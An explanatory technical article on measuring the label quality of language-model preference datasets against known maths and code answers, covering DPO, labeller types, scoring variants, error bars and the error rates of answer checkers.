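# Reward accuracy as a measure of preference-data quality: checking selected and rejected responses against known answers

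## What are preference pairs, and why check them against known answers?

Reward accuracy measures how well the labels in a preference dataset agree with known right answers. Developers use preference datasets to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, once the models can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Each entry is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the selected response, or "chosen" in many papers) and one marked as worse (the rejected response). Training pushes the model towards the selected response and away from the rejected one.

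People used to mark which response in each pair was better. Other models now do much of this marking at a small fraction of the cost, and a dataset may hold more than a hundred thousand pairs whose marks are of unknown quality. Some prompts, though, have answers that can be checked, such as maths problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. For these, one can count how often the selected response is right and the rejected one wrong.

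### One pair, from sampling to training

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find the total for both months. Suppose a model answers twice. The first response halves 48 to get 24 for May, then adds the two months to get 72. The second misreads "half as many" as "twice as many", gets 96 for May and ends with 144. Labelling the first response as better and the second as worse makes them a preference pair.

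In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) made such pairs in bulk. They had Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, write 30 responses to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, with enough randomness that the responses differed. A program then extracted the final number from each response and compared it with the answer key. A response counted as right only if the numbers matched, regardless of its reasoning. A procedure like this, which compares final answers or runs tests, is called an answer check. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the right responses, so that every problem had at least one, and dropped problems on which the model had made no mistakes. They then paired right responses with wrong ones, ten pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

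They trained the model on these pairs, had the new model write fresh responses, and repeated the cycle. After four rounds, the share of GSM8K test problems the model solved had risen from 55.6% to 81.6%.

### What the training loss contains

The training step in that experiment builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older method first trains a separate model to predict which responses people prefer, then trains the language model to score well with that predictor. DPO skips the separate predictor and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs. For a single pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is

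$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_s) - \Delta(y_r)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_s$ is the selected response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole response $y$ given $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting model. $\Delta(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so it measures how much more or less probable the response has become since training began. $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds the model near the reference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for a dataset is the average over its pairs.

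At the start, the model and its copy give each response the same probability, so $\Delta$ is 0 for both responses and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and training has multiplied the probability of the response ending in 72 by about 7.4 and divided that of the response ending in 144 by the same factor. $\Delta$ is then 2 for the first and −2 for the second, $\beta$ times the difference is 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. Swapping the two labels, with the responses unchanged, raises the same model's loss to about 2.13, and further training then pushes it towards 144.

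The only information about quality in the formula is which response is in the $y_s$ position. The formula doesn't use the answer 72. It also treats a slightly better response the same as a much better one, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods.

A mislabelled pair can even affect training more than a correctly labelled one. Rafailov and colleagues derived the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each training adjustment. An adjustment raises the probability of the selected response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it is larger when the model's current ordering contradicts the label. In the Natalia example, once the model has learned to favour 72, the adjustment's weight is about 0.12 with the correct labels and 0.88 with the swapped ones, or about seven times as large.

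This is because the DPO loss is derived from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score and that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability $\sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)$. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can write such a score in terms of the language model itself, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves the expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss. DPO thus fits a hidden score to whatever labels it gets, in the same way whether they favor right answers or tidy layout.

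Even when every pair is labeled correctly, the result also depends on the training loss. DPO's loss measures only the gap between the two responses, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected one falls further. Pang and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the model for raising the probability of the selected response. Each of their pairs matched a right answer with a wrong one. After one round of training on these pairs, the model solved 73.1% of the GSM8K test problems with the added term and 61.8% with plain DPO.

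### Who or what does the labelling

In the original outline of DPO, people compare the responses. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs under a cent. Most of the popular datasets for this type of training are now synthetic, meaning that the responses, the labels or both come from models or rules instead of people. The labeller is whatever decides which response is selected, and four kinds are common.

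A **judge model** is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade or compare responses. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using one to build preference pairs for LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese and English models. The developers drew four responses to each prompt and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They selected the highest-scoring response and rejected the lowest-scoring one, provided the top score was above 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2. Prompts about safety had their own scale. The process produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller of two models, including nearly 15,000 from two maths collections and another 15,000 from a coding collection. Correctness was one of six qualities in the helpfulness score, along with usefulness, relevance, depth, creativity and specificity.

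A **reward model** gives a response a numerical score meant to reflect its quality. Developers typically train it specifically for this task, using earlier preference pairs. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) presents reward models as an intuitive way to scale up data that traditionally came from human annotators. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the highest-scoring response as the selected one and the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

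A **majority vote** needs no grader. The model answers the same problem several times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Prasad and colleagues drew eight responses per maths problem and paired one that gave the most common answer with one that gave the least common, skipping problems where the most common answer had less than half the votes. The method relies on correct responses agreeing and wrong answers varying. If the model keeps making the same mistake, the vote selects that mistake. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which applies majority votes to questions about images, notes that this is most likely where the model struggles.

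**Tests and rules** pick the better response without any model's opinion. Examples include the answer key that Pang and colleagues used and running a program against a test suite. One of the training sources in *RightDiff* (2026), a study of reward models, is a set of code pairs made by planting bugs in programs and ranking each corrected version above the buggy one. The makers of the set also removed comments about the errors so that style would not reveal the label. Other rules ignore the content of the response. Lambert cites the data behind two open models, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, where the selected responses come from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The rule of thumb is that the bigger model usually writes the better response.

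### A model that labels its own data

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model being trained as its own judge. They started with Llama 2 70B, 3,200 human-written examples of good responses and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. A separate, fixed model supplied new prompts. The model being trained wrote four responses to each prompt and graded them, giving up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It graded each response three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and discarded the pair if the scores were tied. Training with DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced the next model, which then wrote and graded the responses used to train the one after it.

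This worked by several measures. GPT-4 preferred the first model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's in 9.9% of comparisons, and the third model's in 20.4%. The model's grading also improved, with its ordering of two responses matching human rankings 78.7% of the time at first and 81.7% two rounds later. But its GSM8K score fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, and on a separate benchmark of conversations it improved less in maths, code and reasoning than in other categories. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak results to their starting prompts, which contained few reasoning tasks. They may well be right, but bad labels on the maths prompts would have produced similar results. The generated prompts had no answer key, so the human rankings could not show which explanation was right.

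A follow-up gives some reason to suspect the labels. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with a smaller model, Mistral-7B. They compared the model's preferences as a judge with those given by its implicit DPO score, the $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the formula above. Across three rounds, the two disagreed on roughly half of all pairs, as expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues then trained the two to agree and used only pairs on which they did, and the resulting models did better on general instructions. But the two can also agree on a wrong answer, and making them more consistent does not help detect such errors.

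### Why maths and code

Finding such errors requires a reference independent of the labeller, and most prompts have none. Lambert illustrates this with two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Readers may prefer either poem, and there is no reference answer to prove them wrong. The question about Natalia's clips does have one, because the number 72 was in the GSM8K answer key before any judge graded a response. Comparing two numbers also takes almost no computation, so one can check every pair in a dataset rather than just a sample.

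Researchers already treat the two kinds of prompt differently when they create preference data. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a judge model, GPT-5-mini, to grade responses to general prompts on four aspects. For problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, it used known answers to determine which response was right. Reward accuracy uses the same answers to check labels from other sources.

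Prasad and colleagues carried out such an audit. They compared their majority vote with ArmoRM and found that the reward model more often ranked a wrong response above a right one on GSM8K, MATH and a set of logic puzzles. Models trained on ArmoRM's labels were also weaker. With the same loss and one round of training, they scored 48.7% on GSM8K, compared with 58.5% for models trained on the majority vote's labels. On MATH, the difference after two rounds was much smaller, 18.1% against 18.7%, although the vote had supplied far fewer training problems there. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the wrong orderings may be a major reason for the weaker results. The comparison is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, because the two labellers also differed in which responses they picked and which problems they left out.

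They inferred that because the labels agree with known answers, the data are good, and that a model trained on the data will therefore be good. This inference is what makes reward accuracy appealing. But measuring the agreement depends on an answer check that can be mistaken. Even if the measurement is sound, data with accurate labels may not be good data, and even if the data are good, a model trained on them may not be.

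## How is reward accuracy calculated?

If we assume for now that the answer check is always correct, a preference pair agrees with the known answer when the selected response is right and the rejected one is wrong, and contradicts it when the reverse is true. If both responses are right or both are wrong, the known answer can't be used to tell which is better. Versions of reward accuracy differ mainly in how they treat these ties.

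### Three scores for one dataset

Strict pair accuracy is the share of all pairs in which the selected response is right and the rejected one is wrong. It counts a tie, where both responses are right or both are wrong, as a failure, the same as a reversed label. Decided-pair accuracy excludes ties and is the share of the remaining pairs in which the labeller selected the right response. Half-credit accuracy is calculated over all pairs and counts each tie as half a success.

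Take a maths dataset with 1,000 pairs, each from a different problem:

| Selected response | Rejected response | Pairs | Strict | Decided-pair | Half-credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | wrong | 520 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong | right | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 250 | 0 | left out | ½ |
| wrong | wrong | 150 | 0 | left out | ½ |
| **Score** | | **1,000** | **52%** | **86.7%** | **72%** |

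The strict score is 520 out of 1,000, and the decided-pair score is 520 out of 600. The half-credit score is 720 out of 1,000, because each of the 400 ties counts as half. All three scores use the same labels and differ only in how they treat ties. Deleting the tied pairs would raise the strict and half-credit scores to 86.7%, but the labeller would be no better at telling right from wrong.

The scores also have different ranges. On these 1,000 pairs, a labeller that chose at random would get about 50% on the decided-pair and half-credit scores but 30% on the strict score, because only 600 pairs contain a right and a wrong response. A perfect labeller would get 100% on the decided-pair score, 80% on half-credit and 60% on strict. A strict score of 52% is therefore nearly three quarters of the way from random to perfect, although 52% would be close to chance on the other two scores.

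Decided-pair accuracy is the most direct measure of how well the labeller recognises right answers. Strict pair accuracy describes the dataset better, since it gives the share of pairs that push the model from a wrong answer towards a right one. Both are needed because they can differ widely. A dataset with 950 ties and 50 correctly ordered pairs has a decided-pair accuracy of 100% and a strict pair accuracy of 5%.

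### Scoring the two sides separately

One can also check the selected and rejected responses separately. Let $s$ be the share of selected responses that are right and $r$ the share of rejected responses that are right. In the example, $s$ is 77% (520 + 250 out of 1,000) and $r$ is 33% (80 + 250).

These two rates are enough to calculate half-credit accuracy. Write $a$ for the share of pairs with a right response selected over a wrong one, $b$ for the share with the reverse, and $c$ for the share with two right responses. Then $s = a + c$ and $r = b + c$, so $s - r = a - b$. The ties make up the remaining $1 - a - b$, and half of them count as successes:

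$$
\text{half-credit accuracy} = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + s - r)
$$

With the example's figures this is ½(1 + 0.77 − 0.33), or 72% again.

Reward accuracy is also the share of individual responses whose labels agree with the answer check. A label agrees when a selected response is right or a rejected one is wrong. This is true of 770 selected responses and 670 rejected ones, or 1,440 out of 2,000 (72%).

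Comparing two responses is often easier than judging one, so a labeller who correctly picks the better of two may not be able to grade each equally well on its own. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that predicts preferences from a language model's internal activity. The probe's accuracy was 5 to 15 points lower when it classified a single response as selected or rejected than when it picked the better of two.

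A high $s$ alone doesn't show that the labels are accurate. If 77% of the rejected responses were also right, the formula would give a half-credit accuracy of 50%, the same as for random labels.

Strict pair accuracy also depends on how the right responses are distributed among the pairs. With $s$ at 77% and $r$ at 33%, it could be anywhere from 44% to 67%. It is never below $s - r$ and never above half-credit accuracy. These bounds help when a paper publishes only the gap between $s$ and $r$, as Prasad and colleagues did for their majority-vote labels on MATH. As they raised the share of votes that the most common answer needed from 10% to 70%, the gap grew from 18 to 68 points. Half-credit accuracy therefore rose from 59% to 84%. Strict pair accuracy was between 18% and 59% at the lowest threshold and between 68% and 84% at the highest.

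### How published work counts pairs

*Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for producing preference data and assesses the data with a criterion very close to strict pair accuracy. A judge model with access to tools, such as web search, ranks five responses to each prompt, and the best and worst become a pair. Annotators examined 800 of the resulting 58,000 pairs by hand and marked a pair "Satisfied" only if the preferred response was correct and the other incorrect.

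The two lower grades are less clearly defined. A pair is "Okay" if "one of them is incorrect" and "Dissatisfied" otherwise. Read literally, this gives the middle grade to a pair whose selected response is wrong and rejected response is right, and the lowest grade to a pair with two right responses. The researchers probably meant that a pair is "Okay" if one of the two conditions for "Satisfied" fails. Ties, where both responses are right or both are wrong, would then get the middle grade, and reversed labels would get the lowest. Scoring the grades as 1, ½ and 0 would then give accuracy with half credit for ties.

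*Anyprefer* separately checked its judge model on 200 image-and-text examples. The judge's accuracy was 89.6% on the 100 examples made with tools and feedback and 67.2% on the 100 made without them. Neither figure can be a plain count out of 100, so both must involve some averaging or partial credit. The difference is large enough that it would remain under most formulas, but it isn't safe to compare either number with a strict score from another dataset.

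A tie can also mean that the labeller had no preference between the two answers. Prasad and colleagues compared their majority vote with the reward model ArmoRM by counting correct orderings, incorrect orderings and ties, which were pairs in which both answers had received the same number of votes. The vote produced more ties than ArmoRM did, and their training loss gave these ties zero weight. A score for the vote therefore also depends on whether one counts the tied pairs.

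No paper appears to set a standard definition of reward accuracy for preference pairs. Researchers use grades, gaps and counts of orderings, and most papers that define the term "reward accuracy" use it for something else. The safest practice is to publish the four counts so that anyone can calculate every version.

### The ceiling on strict pair accuracy

A labeller can select a right response over a wrong one only if the model has written at least one of each. Suppose the model makes $k$ independent attempts at a problem and each is right with probability $p$, the pass rate. All the attempts are right with probability $p^k$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of having both kinds is what remains:

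$$
1 - p^k - (1-p)^k
$$

If the dataset has one pair per problem, and every problem has the same pass rate, no labeller can be expected to exceed this figure on strict pair accuracy. The ceiling is the same for a pass rate of 0.9 as for 0.1:

| Attempts per problem | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.9 or 0.1 | Pass rate 0.99 or 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 4 | 88% | 34% | 4% |
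| 8 | 99% | 57% | 8% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 96% | 26% |

The developers of LLM-jp-4 drew four responses per prompt, Prasad and colleagues drew eight, and Pang and colleagues drew thirty. Even with equally capable models, a perfect labeller would have had very different chances in the three projects of finding a correct response to select and an incorrect one to reject.

Real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling further. If half the problems have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the ceiling for eight attempts is 57%. Applying the formula to the average pass rate of 0.5 would give 99%, so one has to calculate the ceiling for each problem and then average.

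The effect appears in the pairs that Prasad and colleagues built from answer keys as a comparison for their own method. They started with about 6,700 training problems from each of GSM8K and MATH and discarded any that didn't yield both a right and a wrong response. The first round kept about 4,400 GSM8K problems (66%) and 2,700 MATH problems (40%). The starting model solved 41% of GSM8K test problems and 14% of MATH test problems in one attempt. If every training problem had the pass rate for its dataset, the formula would predict keeping 98% of GSM8K problems and 71% of MATH problems. Varying difficulty probably explains much of the gap. The comparison is rough because the pass rates come from different problems and a less random way of generating answers.

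Discarding problems in this way makes a strict pair accuracy of 100% possible on the rest, so a strict score should be reported with the number of discarded problems.

Some developers keep the tied prompts on purpose. *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement* (2024) sorts prompts by whether the model's answers are always correct, always incorrect or mixed. It pairs correct responses with incorrect ones for mixed prompts, and better explanations with worse ones for prompts the model always answers correctly. Including the pairs from always-correct prompts lowers a dataset's strict pair accuracy, even though they aren't labelling errors.

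### How precise the score is

If someone has checked all 1,000 pairs in the example, 52% is simply the strict pair accuracy of that dataset. Uncertainty enters when one wants to know how the same process would do on other problems of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set, and the same reasoning applies to prompts. For a score $q$ that averages ones and zeros over $n$ independent pairs, the standard error and the 95% margin are

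$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}, \qquad \text{margin} = 1.96 \times \text{SE}
$$

With $q = 0.52$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is 1.6 points and the margin is about ±3 points, so the result is compatible with a true strict score between 49% and 55%. The decided-pair score, based on 600 pairs, has a margin of ±2.7 points.

The standard error for half-credit accuracy has to come from the actual spread of the scores, because some pairs score ½ and the formula above is only for ones and zeros. The margin is ±2 points, while the formula above would give ±2.8. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models mistakenly used that formula even on tests with fractional scores.

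These margins also require a large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if all 20 pairs in a sample are correct, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 20 pairs can't establish that a labeller never errs.

The margin of error is wider when several pairs come from one prompt, because a second pair from the same prompt adds less information than a pair from a new prompt. Pairs from one prompt share its difficulty and answer key, and may share responses. If a majority vote determines which responses are selected, the pairs also share the voted answer, and if that answer is wrong, every selected response that gives it is wrong.

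A formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to Kish, gives the size of the effect. The variance grows by a factor of $1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$, where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of pairs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of pairs from the same prompt. If the 1,000 pairs came from 100 prompts, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.3, the factor would be 3.7, and the margin would grow by the square root of that, from ±3 points to ±6. If all ten pairs from a prompt always had the same score, the margin would be almost ±10 points, as with 100 independent pairs.

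Corrections this large occur in practice. Miller found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on a second reading test. The library *evalci* (2026) includes a similar correction for repeated samples. For preference pairs, the simplest remedy is to average the scores within each prompt and treat each prompt as one data point. With fewer than about 50 prompts, even corrected margins of error tend to be too narrow.

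Comparing two labellers is more precise if both label the same pairs of responses. Some pairs are hard for both, and taking the difference between their scores on each pair removes this shared variation. If each labeller's strict score has a margin of ±3.1 points and their scores across pairs have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference is also ±3.1 points. With two separate sets of pairs, it would be ±4.4 points.

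### Other measures with similar names

Reward-model accuracy reverses the roles. It takes a dataset's labels as correct and tests whether a reward model agrees with them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it for a set $S$ of labelled pairs as

$$
\text{acc}_S(R) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,\,y_s,\,y_r) \in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}[R(x,y_s) > R(x,y_r)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[R(x,y_s) = R(x,y_r)] \Big)
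$$

Here $R(x, y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to response $y$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A pair with equal scores counts as half. *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts only pairs in which the better response scores strictly higher. A model that gives every response the same score gets 50% under the first definition and 0% under the second. The choice matters most for graders that use a few whole numbers, since they often give equal scores.

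If the labels in $S$ came from an answer check, so that every pair has a right response selected over a wrong one, then reward-model accuracy equals the decided-pair accuracy the reward model would have if it labelled those pairs itself, except where it gives both responses the same score. This does not establish whether higher accuracy leads to a better trained model.

The "reward accuracy" in a DPO training log is a different measure. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training tool, defines it as the share of examples in which the selected response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. The implicit reward is the term $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the DPO loss, so a high accuracy means only that the model being trained has learned to reproduce the labels. The accuracy could reach 100% even if every label in the dataset were reversed.

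*LLaMa-SciQ* (Allard, Ansaripour and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to compare models for a science chatbot. The models scored between 71% and 80% on 1,000 test pairs. But 43% of the dataset came from students, who were told to produce a better response and a slightly worse one that was "preferably still correct". If both responses in a pair are correct, the log counts the pair as a success when the model ranks them as the student did, but strict pair accuracy always counts it as a failure. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) reports that logged reward accuracy rose from 46% to 63% on pairs whose strict pair accuracy would be 0%, because both final answers were always right.

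The logged reward accuracy also doesn't measure how often the model answers correctly. Razin and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of proposed routes through a network, one valid and one invalid. A valid route visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model couldn't write a single valid route.

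In reinforcement learning, reward accuracy usually applies to single responses. *TTRL* (2025) describes a method that uses a majority vote to choose a presumed correct answer to each problem and rewards only the responses that give it. Reward accuracy is the share of responses whose reward, or lack of one, would be the same if the true answer had been used. It can be far higher than the share of problems on which the presumed answer is right (92% against 37% in one case). Of the scores for pairs, half-credit accuracy is the most similar, because it also averages over single responses. However, exactly half of the responses in preference data are labeled "selected", while the number rewarded in TTRL depends on how many give the most common answer.

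## How far can the answer check itself be trusted?

The scores in the previous section are calculated as if the answer check were always correct. But the check is a program, or sometimes another model, and it marks some correct responses as wrong (false negatives) and some wrong responses as correct (false positives).

### How a maths check works

A maths check begins by extracting the final answer. Developers usually ask the model to put it in a LaTeX box or after a fixed marker, and a program searches for it there. Long solutions can contain several attempts, so the check described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) takes the answer that appears after the reasoning.

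The program then normalises the response's answer and the answer key, removing differences that don't affect the value, such as extra spaces. This step can introduce errors into either one. The Skywork report warns that parsing the answer key can alter its expression, so that even an answer identical to the original key would fail the check.

The last step tests whether the two answers are equivalent. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) examines a typical sequence, in which the program first looks for identical text, then for numbers within 0.01% of each other, and then uses algebra software to test whether the expressions are equal.

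*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of a false negative. The problem is to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has it with probability 1/5. The answer key has 448/15625. A model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but the checker marked it wrong because it wasn't written as a fraction.

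The sequence that Xin examined produces false positives on large numbers. If the answer is 10,000 and the response gives 10,001, the two differ by exactly 0.01% and the check accepts the response. Xin tried off-by-one answers throughout the range, and the check rejected all of them below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up. Counting problems with large answers are a likely source of such errors from a model.

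### How often maths checks err

Rule-based checks mostly err by rejecting right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses from a strong open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They had GPT-4o compare each response with the answer key and used its judgments as the standard, having found that it agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples. At least 98% of the answers the checkers accepted were right. But the checkers accepted only 92% to 95% of the right answers on MATH, 78% to 88% on the harder Skywork-OR1 problems, and 35% to 58% on a general science collection. The checkers also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the harder problems that only those models solve.

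*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of the responses rejected by a rule-based check were in fact right. The formula below uses a different figure, the share of right responses that the check rejects. Xu and colleagues drew four responses to each of about 250,000 problems, or roughly a million in all, and found 87,000 false negatives among 226,000 rejections. If nearly all the responses that the check accepted were right, it rejected about 10% of right responses. The most common causes of false negatives were answers containing ordinary words, formatting, and notation such as an interval written as an inequality.

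Many of these errors come from trivial details. Xin took 4,990 known answers, rewrote them in ways that could not change their meaning, and ran four checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of them. For the library's default configuration, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, often a full stop at the end. Real responses don't contain such rewrites in these proportions, so the percentages aren't error rates for a preference dataset. But because settings can change the results this much, naming a checker is of little use without giving its settings. One of the four checkers also returned no verdict on 12.7% of inputs, and counting a crash as a wrong answer adds these to the false negatives.

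Judge models can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, but they accept more wrong answers than rule-based checks do. On 500 MATH problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports 52 false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based check, compared with 81 false negatives and 168 false positives for a judge model. In one case, the judge accepted a response with empty answer boxes when the correct answer was −50. The false positives made up 33.6% of all 500 responses, so the judge must have accepted an even larger share of the wrong ones.

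In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, at least 94% of the answers that the judges accepted were right, but a high figure was easy to reach because most of the responses were right. On the responses that the rules had already rejected, between 52% and 92% of the answers that general-purpose judges accepted were right, depending on the judge and the problems. The rejected side of a preference dataset may resemble this harder test, since it should consist mainly of wrong responses.

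Some judges also accept text that contains no answer. Huang and colleagues submitted stock phrases, stray symbols and gibberish as answers to 471 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted the symbols 29.7% of the time and one kind of empty explanation 61.6% of the time. xVerify-3B, a judge trained to give its verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted at most about 1% in the categories they highlight. A common compromise is to run a rule-based check first and use a judge only for the answers it rejects. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of right answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and with most judges more than 98% of accepted answers were right.

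The type of checker doesn't determine whether it will mostly accept wrong responses or reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a maths reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Error rates have to be measured for the particular checker, on responses like those in the dataset.

### How a code check works

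A code check extracts the program from the response and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage. Each test supplies an input and compares the program's output with the expected output. The program usually counts as correct only if it passes every test within a time limit.

A correct program can fail because a test is faulty. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) includes a task to find the first repeated character in a piece of text. If no character repeats, the program should return None, a special value in Python. Two of the five example tests expect the text "None" instead, so a correct program fails them. Ficek and colleagues used these tests to show models how to write their own.

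False positives occur when the tests miss a case. A task from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, asks whether every number in a second list is smaller than its counterpart in the first. One test checks that the result for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) is False. A program that compares only the first number in each list passes this test but wrongly returns True for (5, 1) and (2, 3).

MBPP has about three tests per task, and an expanded version, MBPP+, has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) sampled programs from a small coding model and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. The added tests have faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones during a later training run, and could confirm only 47.6% as wrong. In the other cases, the added tests rejected acceptable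 code, used inputs that the task didn't allow or ran out of time, among other causes. The first version of the audit put the confirmed share at 68.8%, but it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

These errors are also concentrated in tasks with weak tests. In the same training run, 45.9% of the accepted programs failed the additional tests on tasks that Zhang had flagged beforehand as weakly tested, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so drawing more responses to the same task doesn't average the error out.

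Other test suites are more reliable. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 model-written repairs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and submitted them to the official judge of the site LeetCode, which rejected four (1.85%). But even contest tests miss some bugs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), AI agents wrote tests that exposed faults in programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. Developers often can't tell whether a test suite is reliable. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) found that only 13.6% of test-based code benchmarks report test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run.

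### What the errors do to the score

Suppose the check marks a right response wrong with probability $a$ and a wrong response right with probability $b$, and that both probabilities are the same for selected and rejected responses. As before, $s$ and $r$ are the shares of selected and rejected responses that are truly right. The measured shares, $s'$ and $r'$, are then

$$
s' = (1-a)s + b(1-s) = b + (1-a-b)s, \qquad r' = b + (1-a-b)r
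$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the separate $b$ and leaves $s' - r' = (1-a-b)(s-r)$. Half-credit accuracy, which counts a tie as half a success, is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(s-r)$. If $H$ is its true value and $H'$ its measured value,

$$
H' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - a - b)\,\big(H - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)
$$

Gupta and Joshi give the same factor, $1-a-b$, for the effect of checker errors on the training signal in reinforcement learning. As long as $a + b$ is below 1, the errors pull the score towards 50%. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the true half-credit accuracy was 72%. With $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, the distance from 50% shrinks from 22 points to 0.85 × 22 = 18.7 points, so the measured score is 68.7%.

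If the errors on the two responses in a pair are independent, strict pair accuracy also falls, from 52% to 47.5%, and decided-pair accuracy falls from 86.7% to 82.5%. Much of the drop in decided-pair accuracy comes from ties, where the two responses are really both right or both wrong. The check now marks about 575 pairs as having exactly one right response, but 59 of these are ties.

Errors within a pair are often linked, because both responses are checked against the same answer key and tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on responses to one problem. Half-credit accuracy depends only on $s'$ and $r'$, so these links don't bias it, provided the error rates are unrelated to how well the labeller does on each problem. The links can, however, bias the strict and decided-pair scores.

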